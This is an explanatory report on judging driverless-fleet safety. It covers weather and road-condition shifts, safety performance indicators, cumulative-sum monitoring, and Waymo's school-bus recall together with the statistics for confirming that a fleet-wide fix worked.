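| Share of miles in snow | Fleet's break-even rate in snow | Multiple of the human rate in snow |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 314 | 42 |
| 5% | 66 | 9 |
| 20% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 100% (a snowy day) | 7.5 | 1 |

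In a city with snow on 5% of its miles, the fleet would have to crash nine times as often in snow as human drivers do before its yearly average was no better than theirs. The yearly average is therefore a poor reason for allowing the cars out in a blizzard. On a snowy day, all the miles are in snow, so the fleet has to be at least as good as human drivers in snow. An operator that can't show this can suspend the service until the roads are clear, which keeps its share of miles in snow at zero.

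Showing that the fleet's injury crash rate in snow is no higher than the human rate may not take long. By the rule of three, if the fleet drove 400,000 miles in snow without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 7.5 per million miles, the assumed human rate. If it had one crash, it would need about 630,000 miles to reach the same bound. But these figures assume that the risk on each mile is independent of the others. A thousand cars could cover 400,000 miles in a few days of one storm, which would be much weaker evidence than the same mileage spread over many storms.

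## How to tell whether roads are shifting toward difficult conditions

A fleet may record more flooded streets and closed lanes this year than last because the roads have become harder, because the operator has moved to harder roads, or because the cars have become better at recognising these conditions. The right response depends on the cause. If the roads have changed, the assessor has to recalculate the fleet's average with a larger share of difficult conditions. If the operator moved, it can move back. If detection improved, the older figures understated a risk that was already there.

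### Three explanations for the same rise

Operators often change where their cars drive. In the first half of 2026, Waymo merged its San Francisco Bay Area service zones, expanded its airport service and added Atlanta to its safety analysis. Its move onto freeways the year before would have exposed its cars to more lane closures even if road crews had closed no more lanes than usual.

In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), working at Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, trained a program to identify which of two data sets a recorded driving scene came from. If the two sets contain the same mix of scenes, the program is right 50% of the time. The software version was the same throughout. The program was right 53.3% of the time when the sets came from different weeks in one region, and 66.5% of the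 time when they came from different regions in the same week. The mix therefore differed much more between regions than between weeks, although a few weeks of data can't show a slow change over years.

There is a test for each explanation:

- The operator moved. Follow the same road segments at the same hours over time, and leave out everything the fleet has added since.
- Detection improved. Use records that don't depend on the fleet, such as rain gauges or the road authority's list of closures. The operator can also run old recordings through the new software and see how many more difficult encounters it finds.
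- The roads changed. Compare human crash rates on those same segments before and after. If the streets have become harder for everybody, people should crash more there too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet's difficult encounters more than triple in a year:

| | Miles (millions) | Difficult encounters | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, original streets | 10 | 500 | 50 |
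| Year 1 recordings, new software | 10 | 540 | 54 |
| Year 2, original streets | 15 | 825 | 55 |
| Year 2, new streets | 5 | 775 | 155 |
| Year 2, all streets | 20 | 1,600 | 80 |

The rate of encounters rose by 30 per million miles, from 50 to 80. New streets account for 25 of that and better detection for 4, which leaves 1 for a change on the roads. If only detection had changed, the original streets would have produced 810 encounters in year 2, or 54 per million miles. They produced 15 more, but chance could easily move the count by 28 either way, so the extra encounters are no evidence that the roads have changed.

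The human comparison is the weakest of the three tests. Police records take months to arrive, and human mileage on a single street is an estimate. Human crash rates can also stay flat while a condition that mainly causes problems for driverless cars becomes more common, as might happen with coned-off lanes. A rise in the human crash rate is therefore evidence that the roads have changed, but a flat rate doesn't rule it out.

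### Measuring how far the mix has moved

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a simple measure of shift. Take each condition's share of driving when the operator released the software, *wᵢ*, and its share now, *vᵢ*. The distance between the two mixes is

*D* = ½ × (|*v*₁ − *w*₁| + |*v*₂ − *w*₂| + … + |*vₙ* − *wₙ*|)

*D* runs from 0 for identical mixes of conditions to 1 for mixes with no conditions in common. In the paper's example, a machine works in four conditions, with success rates of 98%, 95%, 86% and 94%. The conditions' shares of the driving move from 60%, 20%, 5% and 15% to 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The changes add up to 40 percentage points, and *D* is half that, or 0.20, meaning that a fifth of the driving has moved to a different condition. The overall failure rate rises by about half, from 3.8% to 5.75%, though the machine performs as before in each condition.

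Doubling the advantage over guessing of Lu and colleagues' program gives a lower limit on the same distance. The distance is at least 0.07 between weeks and at least 0.33 between regions.

The distance is the same whether driving shifts toward harder or easier streets, so a fleet that moved a fifth of its driving from the hardest streets to the easiest would also score 0.20. An assessor has to put the new shares into the weighted average to find out whether the change matters. The list of conditions should include a category for unclassified driving. Otherwise, new kinds of difficulty are counted in the old categories and the mix appears steady.

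### Heavy rain and flooding

Rain has become heavier in most American cities, but far too slowly to explain a change in a fleet's record from one year to the next. Climate Central's *Extreme Precipitation in a Warming Climate* (2026) used hourly records from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for 144 cities. Between 1970 and 2025, rainfall per rainy hour rose in 129 of them, by 15% on average, or about a quarter of a percent a year.

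The measure divides a year's rain by the number of hours in which it rained, so it can rise while total rainfall falls. A rise does not show that cars now drive more of their miles in the rain. Climate Central switched from one NOAA source to another after 2011, which might have affected the trend.

Flooding can increase faster than rainfall because drains have a fixed capacity. Heavier rain mostly fills the drains until it exceeds that capacity, and then the extra water stays on the street. New York's system can handle up to 1.75 inches of rain an hour, according to *July is flash flood emergency season now* (Freedman and Gilbert, 2026), and more than three inches fell in one hour in 2021.

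The National Weather Service's warnings are the easiest flood record to obtain. By mid-July 2025 it had issued 3,160 flash flood warnings, more than in the same period of any other year since records began in 1986, according to Axios (2025). But experts quoted in FOX 4's *Record flood warnings issued in 2025* (2025) attributed the high count partly to better technology, so some of the rise may come from improved detection. A warning also covers a wide area and doesn't identify the streets that flooded.

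The highest level of warning, the flash flood emergency, has not risen steadily:

| Year | By 21 July | Whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38 | 93 |
| 2025 | 49 | 55 |
| 2026 | 32 | – |

More than half of the 2024 emergencies came after 21 July, but only six of the 2025 emergencies did, so a count for part of 2026 is almost useless for predicting the full-year total.

Local trends can also move in the opposite direction from the national one. Kansas City had slightly fewer warnings than average during the record season of 2025. In 2026, national emergencies were fewer than at the same point in the two previous years, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Philly region has been a national hot spot this year* (2026) reported that the weather office covering Philadelphia had issued a record 147 flood warnings by early September. An assessor should use gauges and warnings from the streets where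 the fleet drives.

### Smoke and roadworks

Two public records track smoke. NOAA maps smoke plumes from satellite images, and the Environmental Protection Agency collects fine-particle readings from ground monitors. The satellites also pick up smoke too high to affect drivers, while the monitors measure the weight of particles in the air, not how far a camera can see. Airport weather stations record visibility, but only at the airport. To find a trend relevant to a fleet, an assessor would have to count the hours of poor visibility near its service area each year and separate smoke from fog. A few seasons won't be enough, because one large fire can dominate a year. Smoke can also coincide with other difficult conditions. Freedman and Gilbert describe New York going from a heat wave and Canadian wildfire smoke to flash floods on 18 July 2026.

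Many US road agencies publish live feeds of roadwork closures in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange. The feeds can help check whether a fleet's operator knew about a particular closure, but they are poor evidence of a trend. When another agency joins, the number of listed roadworks rises even if crews are doing no more work, and a listed closure may start late or not happen. To measure a trend, an assessor would need several years of archived feeds from the same agencies, covering the same roads.

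Waymo's repeated entries into closed lanes are evidence of how its cars handled roadworks, but they do not show whether closures were becoming more or less common.

### Power cuts

US electricity customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) report *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Hurricanes and other major events caused 80% of those hours. Without such events, customers lose power for about two hours in a typical year, and EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026) still gives about two hours for the mainland. The official yearly figures therefore show one very bad year, but no sign that everyday power cuts are getting longer.

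By contrast, a customer survey by the research firm J.D. Power found that customers' longest power cuts averaged 8.1 hours in 2022 and 12.8 hours by mid-2025, according to OK Energy Today's *Study—power outages last longer across the US* (2025). The two results are compatible because the survey asked about each customer's longest power cut, and storms often cause those.

National averages for power outages are a poor guide to the conditions any one fleet faces. In 2024, customers in South Carolina went without power for an average of nearly 53 hours, compared with less than two in Arizona, where Waymo has driven the most miles.

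The average also doesn't show how many signals went dark at once, which mattered most in San Francisco. Suppose a town has 100,000 customers. The average is one hour a year if all of them lose power for the same hour, or if a different 2,000 lose power for an hour in each of 50 weeks. Only the first case is likely to overload remote assistance. An assessor should ask the local utility for the peak number of customers without power in each outage, or ask the city how many signals were dark.

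### E-bikes and scooters

E-bike injuries have risen sharply. *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns* (Tark, 2026), a staff report from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, uses a national sample of hospitals to estimate injuries. Emergency visits for e-bike injuries averaged an estimated 6,300 a year from 2017 to 2021 and reached 59,200 in 2024.

Part of the latest increase may come from better recording. In 2024 the commission introduced a separate code for e-bikes, and its staff also interviewed patients, which moved 53 cases in the sample from ordinary bicycles to e-bikes. Better recording cannot explain the whole rise, because visits had already risen significantly between 2022 and 2023, before the new code.

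The trend for e-scooters is less clear. Emergency-room visits rose from 10,600 in 2017 to 79,300 in 2024, but the 2024 figure is not significantly higher than that of any year since 2019. E-scooter injuries have risen fastest in the emergency-room data, but USAFacts notes that e-bike deaths have risen faster than e-scooter deaths. The commission considers its death counts anecdotal, and those for the most recent years are incomplete.

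None of these figures measures how many e-bike riders a driverless car meets. In a follow-up of 88 e-bike injuries, Tark found that only 24% involved a motor vehicle. Still, a rise this large probably means that city streets now carry more e-bikes. Bicycle counters and trip records from rental companies could show whether this is true on the streets where a fleet drives.

### More driverless cars, and people who are used to them

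Driverless cars are a growing part of the traffic. Waymo's published total rose from about 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million three months later. If a fleet doubles on the same streets, each car meets another car from the fleet about twice as often per mile, and the total number of such meetings roughly quadruples. That creates more chances for failures such as several identical cars waiting for each other at a junction. Outsiders can estimate the trend from Waymo's mileage by map cell, but only for Waymo's own cars.

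People may also change how they behave around driverless cars. A pedestrian who has learned that the cars always stop may step out sooner, and a driver may cut in more boldly. The other changes affect how often situations occur, but here the cars would meet the same situations with different consequences. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls a change in how often situations occur a covariate shift, and a change in the right answer for the same situation a concept shift. If people adapt, the old failure rate for "pedestrian at the kerb" may no longer apply, in which case reweighting the old rates will give the wrong average.

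No one has shown a trend in such adaptation, and there is no regular public count of it. A city could film the same junctions every year and compare how closely people cross in front of driverless cars and human-driven ones. Operators could do this from their own recordings.

### Early indicators in the fleet's own data

Crashes are too rare to give early warning of a shift. More frequent events can, if the operator counts them consistently:

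| Indicator | What a rise may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles in each difficult condition | The roads or the weather have changed | New routes or hours, a new definition |
| Encounters that match no known category | New kinds of situation are appearing | Staff are sorting encounters more finely |
| Remote-assistance requests per mile | The software is uncertain more often | A new rule about when to ask |
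| Hard braking per mile | Traffic is less predictable | A change in braking software |
| Traffic-rule breaches per mile | The cars are misreading signs, cones or signals | Stricter review of recordings |

Most of these measures can also fall without the roads getting easier. For example, requests for help drop if an operator tells its cars to ask less often. Operators should therefore mark on the chart every change to the software or to how a measure is defined.

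There is some evidence that frequent, mild events resemble serious ones. Lu and colleagues sorted cut-ins, where another vehicle moves in front of the car, into 27 groups. They compared how one month's events were spread across the groups with a separately collected list of a year's problems. The two agreed well, with a correlation of 0.76. However, the data come from one company, and outsiders can't check the proprietary measure of driving discomfort used elsewhere in the study.

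*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes signals that are available before anyone has judged whether the car behaved correctly. An operator can measure how far the software's internal description of each scene has drifted from its training data, watch for falling confidence, or run a separate detector for unfamiliar scenes. These signals are fast but indirect, and the software can report high confidence when it is wrong, so the operator also needs people to review a sample of ordinary driving.

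### Safety performance indicators under UL 4600

An indicator is of little use unless someone decides in advance what value would be a problem. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires this through safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post by Koopman that credits Aaron Kane as co-author, defines each indicator as a measured quantity, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that depends on it. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the operator has to revise its argument.

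For example, a safety case might claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes. A safety performance indicator for that claim could be the number of wrongful entries per 10,000 closures encountered, with a threshold of one. "Our cars entered seven closed lanes" is not a safety performance indicator because it has no threshold.

Some thresholds only make sense for a whole fleet. The blog post's example is a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet driving four million miles a week would expect about 0.84 such incidents in 13 weeks. If it is exactly on budget, it will have two or more in about one 13-week period out of five, so two incidents don't prove that it is over budget. It will have four or more only about 1% of the time, provided the incidents are independent.

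Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. The standard does not allow an operator to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also requires the operator to link each measurement to the software version that produced it and to consider whether an update needs new indicators. Both requirements help separate a change on the roads from a change in the cars.

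When an indicator crosses its threshold, the operator can slow the cars, close parts of the operating domain, or in an extreme case ground the fleet while it looks for the cause. It may then have to change the software, the safety case or the indicators.

Ratiu and colleagues also examine how the scheme can fail. An indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim is false, large parts of a safety case may have no indicator, and a warning may come too late. They suggest a second layer of indicators to monitor the first, including one that would flag any harm that occurred when no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. Waymo's closed-lane entries illustrate the first problem, because an indicator based on injury crashes would have stayed within its threshold throughout.

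The company also sets its own thresholds. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case. An assessor should ask when the company set each threshold and whether it has ever relaxed one after a violation.

### A cumulative-sum chart by hand

A threshold on each week's count misses a moderate rise that lasts. A cumulative-sum chart catches it by adding up the excess over several periods. Suppose a fleet normally has 2 incidents per period, and the assessor wants an alarm if the rate has risen to 4. The chart follows the rule

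*Sₜ* = the larger of 0 and *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − *k*

where *xₜ* is the number of incidents in period *t* and *k* is the reference value, subtracted each time. For independent incidents the best choice is

*k* = (4 − 2) / ln(4/2) = 2/0.693 = 2.89

At this count, the evidence for the two rates is equal. Higher counts favour a rate of 4 and raise the sum, while lower counts favour 2 and lower it. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of low counts doesn't hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold, here 5.

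| Period | Incidents | Previous sum + incidents − 2.89 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 2.89 = −0.89 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2.89 = −1.89 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2.89 = 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.11 + 2 − 2.89 = −0.78 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2.89 = 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.11 + 5 − 2.89 = 3.22 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.22 + 4 − 2.89 = 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 8 | 6 | 4.33 + 6 − 2.89 = 7.44 | 7.44, alarm |

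The alarm comes in the eighth period, which is the fourth with a higher count. Together, those four counts are about 176 times as likely at a rate of 4 as at a rate of 2.

With any such chart, reducing false alarms means taking longer to detect a real change. With these settings, a fleet whose rate stays at 2 gets a false alarm about once in 180 periods, or every three and a half years if the periods are weeks. If the rate jumps to 4, the alarm takes about five periods on average. A simpler rule, which sounds an alarm after any single period with seven or more incidents, would not have sounded one in the example. Its false-alarm rate is similar, about one in 220 periods, but it takes an average of nine periods to detect the same jump.

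Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds nearly one period to the delay. A smaller rise in incidents, from 2 to 3, could go unnoticed for a long time because 3 is barely above the reference value.

Several things can spoil the chart:

- Growing mileage. If the fleet doubles its miles, the count doubles from 2 to 4 at the same rate per mile, and the chart will usually sound an alarm within a few periods. The assessor can define a period as a fixed number of miles instead of a week.
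- Clusters. The seven Waymo cars that drove into roadworks on 18 May 2026 would add up to 7 − 2.89 = 4.11 to the sum in one day, and eight cars would set off the alarm by themselves. Counting each closure or storm as one event avoids this, with a separate chart for how many cars each event involves.
- Many charts. Someone who follows five indicators in ten cities has 50 charts and should expect a false alarm about every four periods.

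An alarm means only that the count has probably risen. The assessor still has to find out which of the three explanations applies.

### Which findings would show a shift that matters

A convincing case needs several findings together:

1. Difficult encounters per mile have risen on the same streets, at the same hours, by more than chance and clustering can explain.
2. The rise remains when the operator runs old and new recordings through the same software.
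3. An independent record, such as gauges or closure permits for those streets, shows a similar rise.
4. The fleet does worse than human drivers in that condition, and its share of miles has moved well towards the break-even share.

The first three show that the roads have changed, and the fourth shows that the change threatens the fleet's advantage. If human drivers are also crashing more on the same streets, there is stronger evidence that the roads have changed, but human drivers also face part of the fleet's extra risk.

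A rise in the number of incidents doesn't show that roads are shifting toward difficult conditions if mileage is also growing. A national trend in rain or power cuts isn't enough to show it either, nor is a run of recalls, which may reflect closer attention from the regulator. Even a well-measured shift, such as more heavy rain, doesn't threaten the fleet's safety advantage if the fleet is also safer than human drivers in that condition.

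Outsiders can check the third finding in many cities and can use police records to track crashes by human drivers, but they depend on the operator for the rest. Popov and colleagues assume that car companies collect the driving data needed to model each condition on a large scale. The operator of a driverless fleet can know which street each car was on at any moment, what the weather was, when the car braked hard or requested remote assistance, and which software it was running. Waymo does not publish its miles by condition, or regular counts of remote-assistance requests or hard braking. Monthly totals for a fixed set of streets, with each software change marked, would let an outsider run most of these tests without seeing any recordings.

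## How to check that a fleet-wide fix has worked

A working update can correct a driving error in all of an operator's cars within days, including those that have not yet made the error, which no campaign can do for human drivers. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and illegal passes fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a police estimate that about 98% of the drivers ticketed in one school term did not get a second ticket. But a ticket corrects only the driver who receives it, so thousands of others still passed buses illegally.

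This is the best answer to the worry that identical cars share their faults, because they also share the repair. It holds if three things are true:

- The operator has found the cause.
- The repair covers every way in which the cars fail in that condition.
- The repair makes nothing else worse.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it is to be sure of any of them.

### The school-bus recall

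On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off. It also records that the car then drove along the far side of the bus, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

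The Austin district had documented 19 violations by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. Atlanta's schools had reported six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). None of the cars hit anyone, but in one Austin case, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove on.

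Waymo explained the problem in recall 25E084, which it filed with NHTSA in December. Its software includes features that keep a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. These features had not caused this problem before the release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

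A change to one part of the software had therefore made another part behave worse. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but none of those miles were driven on the August release. Koopman argues that miles driven on older versions are doubtful evidence about the current one, and this case supports him.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in illegal passes. On 30 October, the company decided on a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule, and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer as saying that the updates had made its cars "better than human drivers" in this respect.

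### Violations after the update

The Austin district complained on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened after 5 November, when Waymo told it the update was in place. Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, because some cars still had the old software until 17 November.

Later violations are harder to explain away. By mid-January the district had counted 24. Allowing for holidays, the five new ones fell within about five school weeks, or one a week, compared with roughly one and a half a week in the autumn. A drop that small could easily be due to chance. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts Atlanta's total at nine by late January, and *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Talk1370, 2026) reports another Austin violation on 25 March. An assistant chief of the Austin school police compared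 the cars with ticketed drivers and told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning".

At least one of these violations had a different cause from the one in the recall. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, the car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The hotfix could have prevented this violation only if it also made the software reject a wrong answer from remote assistance.

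| How the cars failed | Evidence | Does the hotfix address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped or slowed, then moved off to avoid blocking the bus | Waymo's recall report | Yes |
| Did not visibly slow or stop | Koopman's reading of the videos | Unclear. Waymo mentions unspecified "other enhancements". |
| Stopped, asked for help and got a wrong answer | NTSB, 12 January | Not as described |

Koopman says the stated cause doesn't match many of the videos, and there is some support for this in the numbers. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the two districts had documented 25 violations by late November. The comparison is rough because some of those violations may never have led to a citation. But Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Most likely, Waymo found and repaired one real cause, but others remained.

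### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had "received no citations since March 2026".

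Both statements can be true, because the November update may have left much of the problem in place and later changes may have fixed it. In that case the recall remedy failed, but the current software may be good.

NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the public cannot see the agency's total count. Even if a clear majority of the incidents came after the update, that would not show that the update did nothing, because the period after it is much longer and the fleet has grown. In an invented example, the cars met 18,000 stopped school buses before the update and illegally passed 30, then met 144,000 afterwards and illegally passed 40. Most of the violations came after the update, but the failure rate fell from 1 in 600 to 1 in 3,600.

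### How many clean encounters are enough

The check should count how often the fleet encounters the situation the fix addresses, instead of how many miles it drives. A fleet can drive tens of millions of miles during the summer holidays and encounter hardly any school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

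Comparisons with human drivers also need the number of encounters with school buses. Koopman divides Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by a local fleet of about 200 cars to get 12%, and estimates that about 1% of human drivers were caught. But a Waymo car drives roughly 70,000 miles a year, perhaps five times as far as a private car, so it also encounters more buses. Adjusting for mileage would shrink the gap from twelvefold to two- or threefold. Blad cites an estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, but this doesn't give a failure rate without the number of encounters.

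The procedure has four steps:

1. Define an encounter and a failure in advance. An encounter might be any approach to a school bus for which the law requires a stop. Every illegal pass counts as a failure, whether the software or a remote assistant made the mistake.
2. Choose the failure rate to rule out. The human rate per encounter is a natural ceiling if somebody can measure it, and a city may want a stricter one.
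3. Calculate how many encounters without a failure would rule it out.
4. Increase that number if the encounters are not independent.

For the third step, the rule of three works with encounters in place of miles. Ruling out a failure rate *p* with 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* independent encounters without a failure, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Failures along the way raise the requirement:

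| Rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |

A good repair can still fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 encounters. After a failure, the operator should continue to the next column of the table and keep the failure in the count, starting a new count only if the software changes. If the operator could start again from zero after each failure, a fleet with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass after about 20 attempts on average.

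Taxis meet the same bus at the same stop morning after morning, so the encounters are not independent. Suppose the 30,000 encounters happen at 300 stops, 100 at each, and the correlation between two encounters at one stop is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so they count as only about 5,000 independent encounters. If none of them ends in failure, that rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,700. More encounters at the same stops would hardly help, since no stop can count as more than 20 independent encounters. To match 30,000 independent encounters, the fleet would need data from more than 1,500 stops. The assessor has to estimate the correlation from incidents before the repair, because a run without failures provides no data for estimating it.

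### What eight months without a citation show

About 20 school weeks fell between late March and early November 2026. At the previous autumn's pace, Austin's cameras would have recorded nearly 30 violations in that time. If the cameras kept running and the cars met buses as often as before, an absence of citations is very strong evidence that the cars improved in Austin.

It is much weaker evidence that the failure rate is now very low. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000, the fleet had about 60,000 encounters over those 20 weeks, enough to rule out a rate above 1 in 20,000, provided that every failure would have led to a citation. But many failures may not lead to one. Waymo found the first event it traced to the August release through its own monitoring, and that event brought no citation.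 When a bus has no cameras, a citation depends on a witness. Every district bus in Austin has cameras, but the city accounted for only about a tenth of the fleet's miles in the first half of 2026. If it also had a tenth of the encounters, that would be 6,000, enough to rule out only rates above 1 in 2,000, before any allowance for clustering.

Waymo could do much to show whether a fix has worked by publishing encounters and failures for each month and software version, including the failures that only its own cars recorded.

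### Testing a repair before every car has it

An operator can't wait for 30,000 encounters before it releases an urgent repair, so it relies on other tests first.

Replaying past incidents can test a repair as well as trace a cause. If the simulated car now stays behind the bus, the repair works on that recording. But once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, the recording no longer shows what other road users would have done, and the simulator has to model their reactions. Engineers may also have adjusted the software until it passed these cases. The operator can guard against that by keeping some incidents from the engineers until the final test and by varying the rest, for instance by changing the light, the make of bus or the direction of approach. Passing all 25 incidents from Austin and Atlanta would still prove little about the failure rate, because even 25 successes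 in randomly chosen encounters could not rule out a rate of 11%.

A test with real buses has the same weakness, because a parked bus in an empty lot lacks the traffic, turning cars and children of a real stop. In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the test.

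The operator also has to look for new faults. The hotfix makes cars more willing to stay put, so a car may now block an ambulance or a city bus that needs to pull out. The operator can run a large library of ordinary and difficult scenes through the old and new software and examine every scene in which the new one does worse. It should also check the load on remote assistance staff. If the new software sends a help request at every stopped bus, they could get more requests than they can handle at eight in the morning.

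Staged release then gives the update to a few cars first, with the rest as a control group. Suppose a tenth of the fleet gets the new software and has 300 of the fleet's 3,000 school-bus encounters in a week. If the old software fails once in 100 encounters and the repair does nothing, the updated cars should have about three failures, with only a 5% chance of none. A week is enough to catch a useless repair for a common fault, but far too short to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

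When the old software is dangerous, a slow rollout exposes people to it for longer. Waymo took 12 days to install the hotfix, and the last citation it linked to the fault came on 14 November, three days before the rollout finished.

### Avoiding a condition and learning to handle it

An operator can reduce the danger in the meantime by shrinking the operating domain. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm on school days. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused. The company pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries. If Waymo had stopped during those hours, human drivers would have carried many of its passengers instead, some of them past school buses.

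That objection is fair against withdrawing the whole service for eight hours a day, but weaker against a narrower limit. Koopman suggests routing cars away from scheduled stops at the scheduled times, tracking the buses, or treating every stopped school bus as if children were boarding. He notes that Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo could have tried a measure like these, with little disruption to its passengers, while it worked on the software.

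Such a limit can make the failures disappear without any improvement in the driving, because

failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

Avoidance lowers the first factor and competence lowers the second. In this invented example, they produce the same record:

| | Encounters per million miles | Failures per encounter | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
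| Cars avoid school buses | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Cars handle school buses better | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

The two fleets differ when a bus appears unexpectedly, such as on a detour or a school trip at noon. The fleet that avoids buses is then ten times as likely as the other to drive past it. Waymo's failures at roadworks recurred in a similar way. Its cars entered closed lanes three more times just after the company had acted to reduce their exposure to roadworks.

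Avoiding school buses also slows the collection of evidence, since a fleet that meets a tenth as many buses needs ten times as long to collect 30,000 encounters. Koopman proposes putting safety drivers in the cars near school buses until the repair is shown to work. The cars would then meet buses with a person ready to brake, and these encounters would provide evidence as long as the operator counts every time the driver has to step in as a failure.

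For some conditions, avoidance can be a permanent fix. A taxi service loses little if its cars never enter a flooded underpass, as long as they can recognise one and stop short of it. But a fleet that serves residential streets on school days will meet school buses there, so its cars have to be able to stop for them.

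## How to decide whether a good average is enough

Whether a fleet with a good average and a recurring failure should keep operating depends partly on measurement and partly on values. Some people think only the total harm matters, while others think certain failures are unacceptable even when the total is low. California took a third position in November 2026, when it closed one kind of road to Waymo's fleet and left the rest open.

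### The case for relying on the average

An injury prevented on a dry street at noon matters as much as one caused in roadworks at night. If a fleet prevents ten injuries on ordinary streets and causes one in roadworks, nine fewer people get hurt. Banning the fleet would prevent that one injury but allow the other ten. The ten people are easy to overlook because their crashes never happened, so nobody can name them.

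Waymo's published rates allow a rough estimate of how many injury crashes a complete ban would add. The fleet has about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark and drives about four million miles a week. If people drove all those miles instead, they would have about 12 more injury crashes a week. That is probably an overestimate, because taxis also drive empty between passengers. Suppose half the miles are empty and the passengers would otherwise drive themselves. People would then drive two million miles a week and have about 7.5 injury crashes, compared with 2.7 for the fleet over its four million, so the ban would add about five a week.

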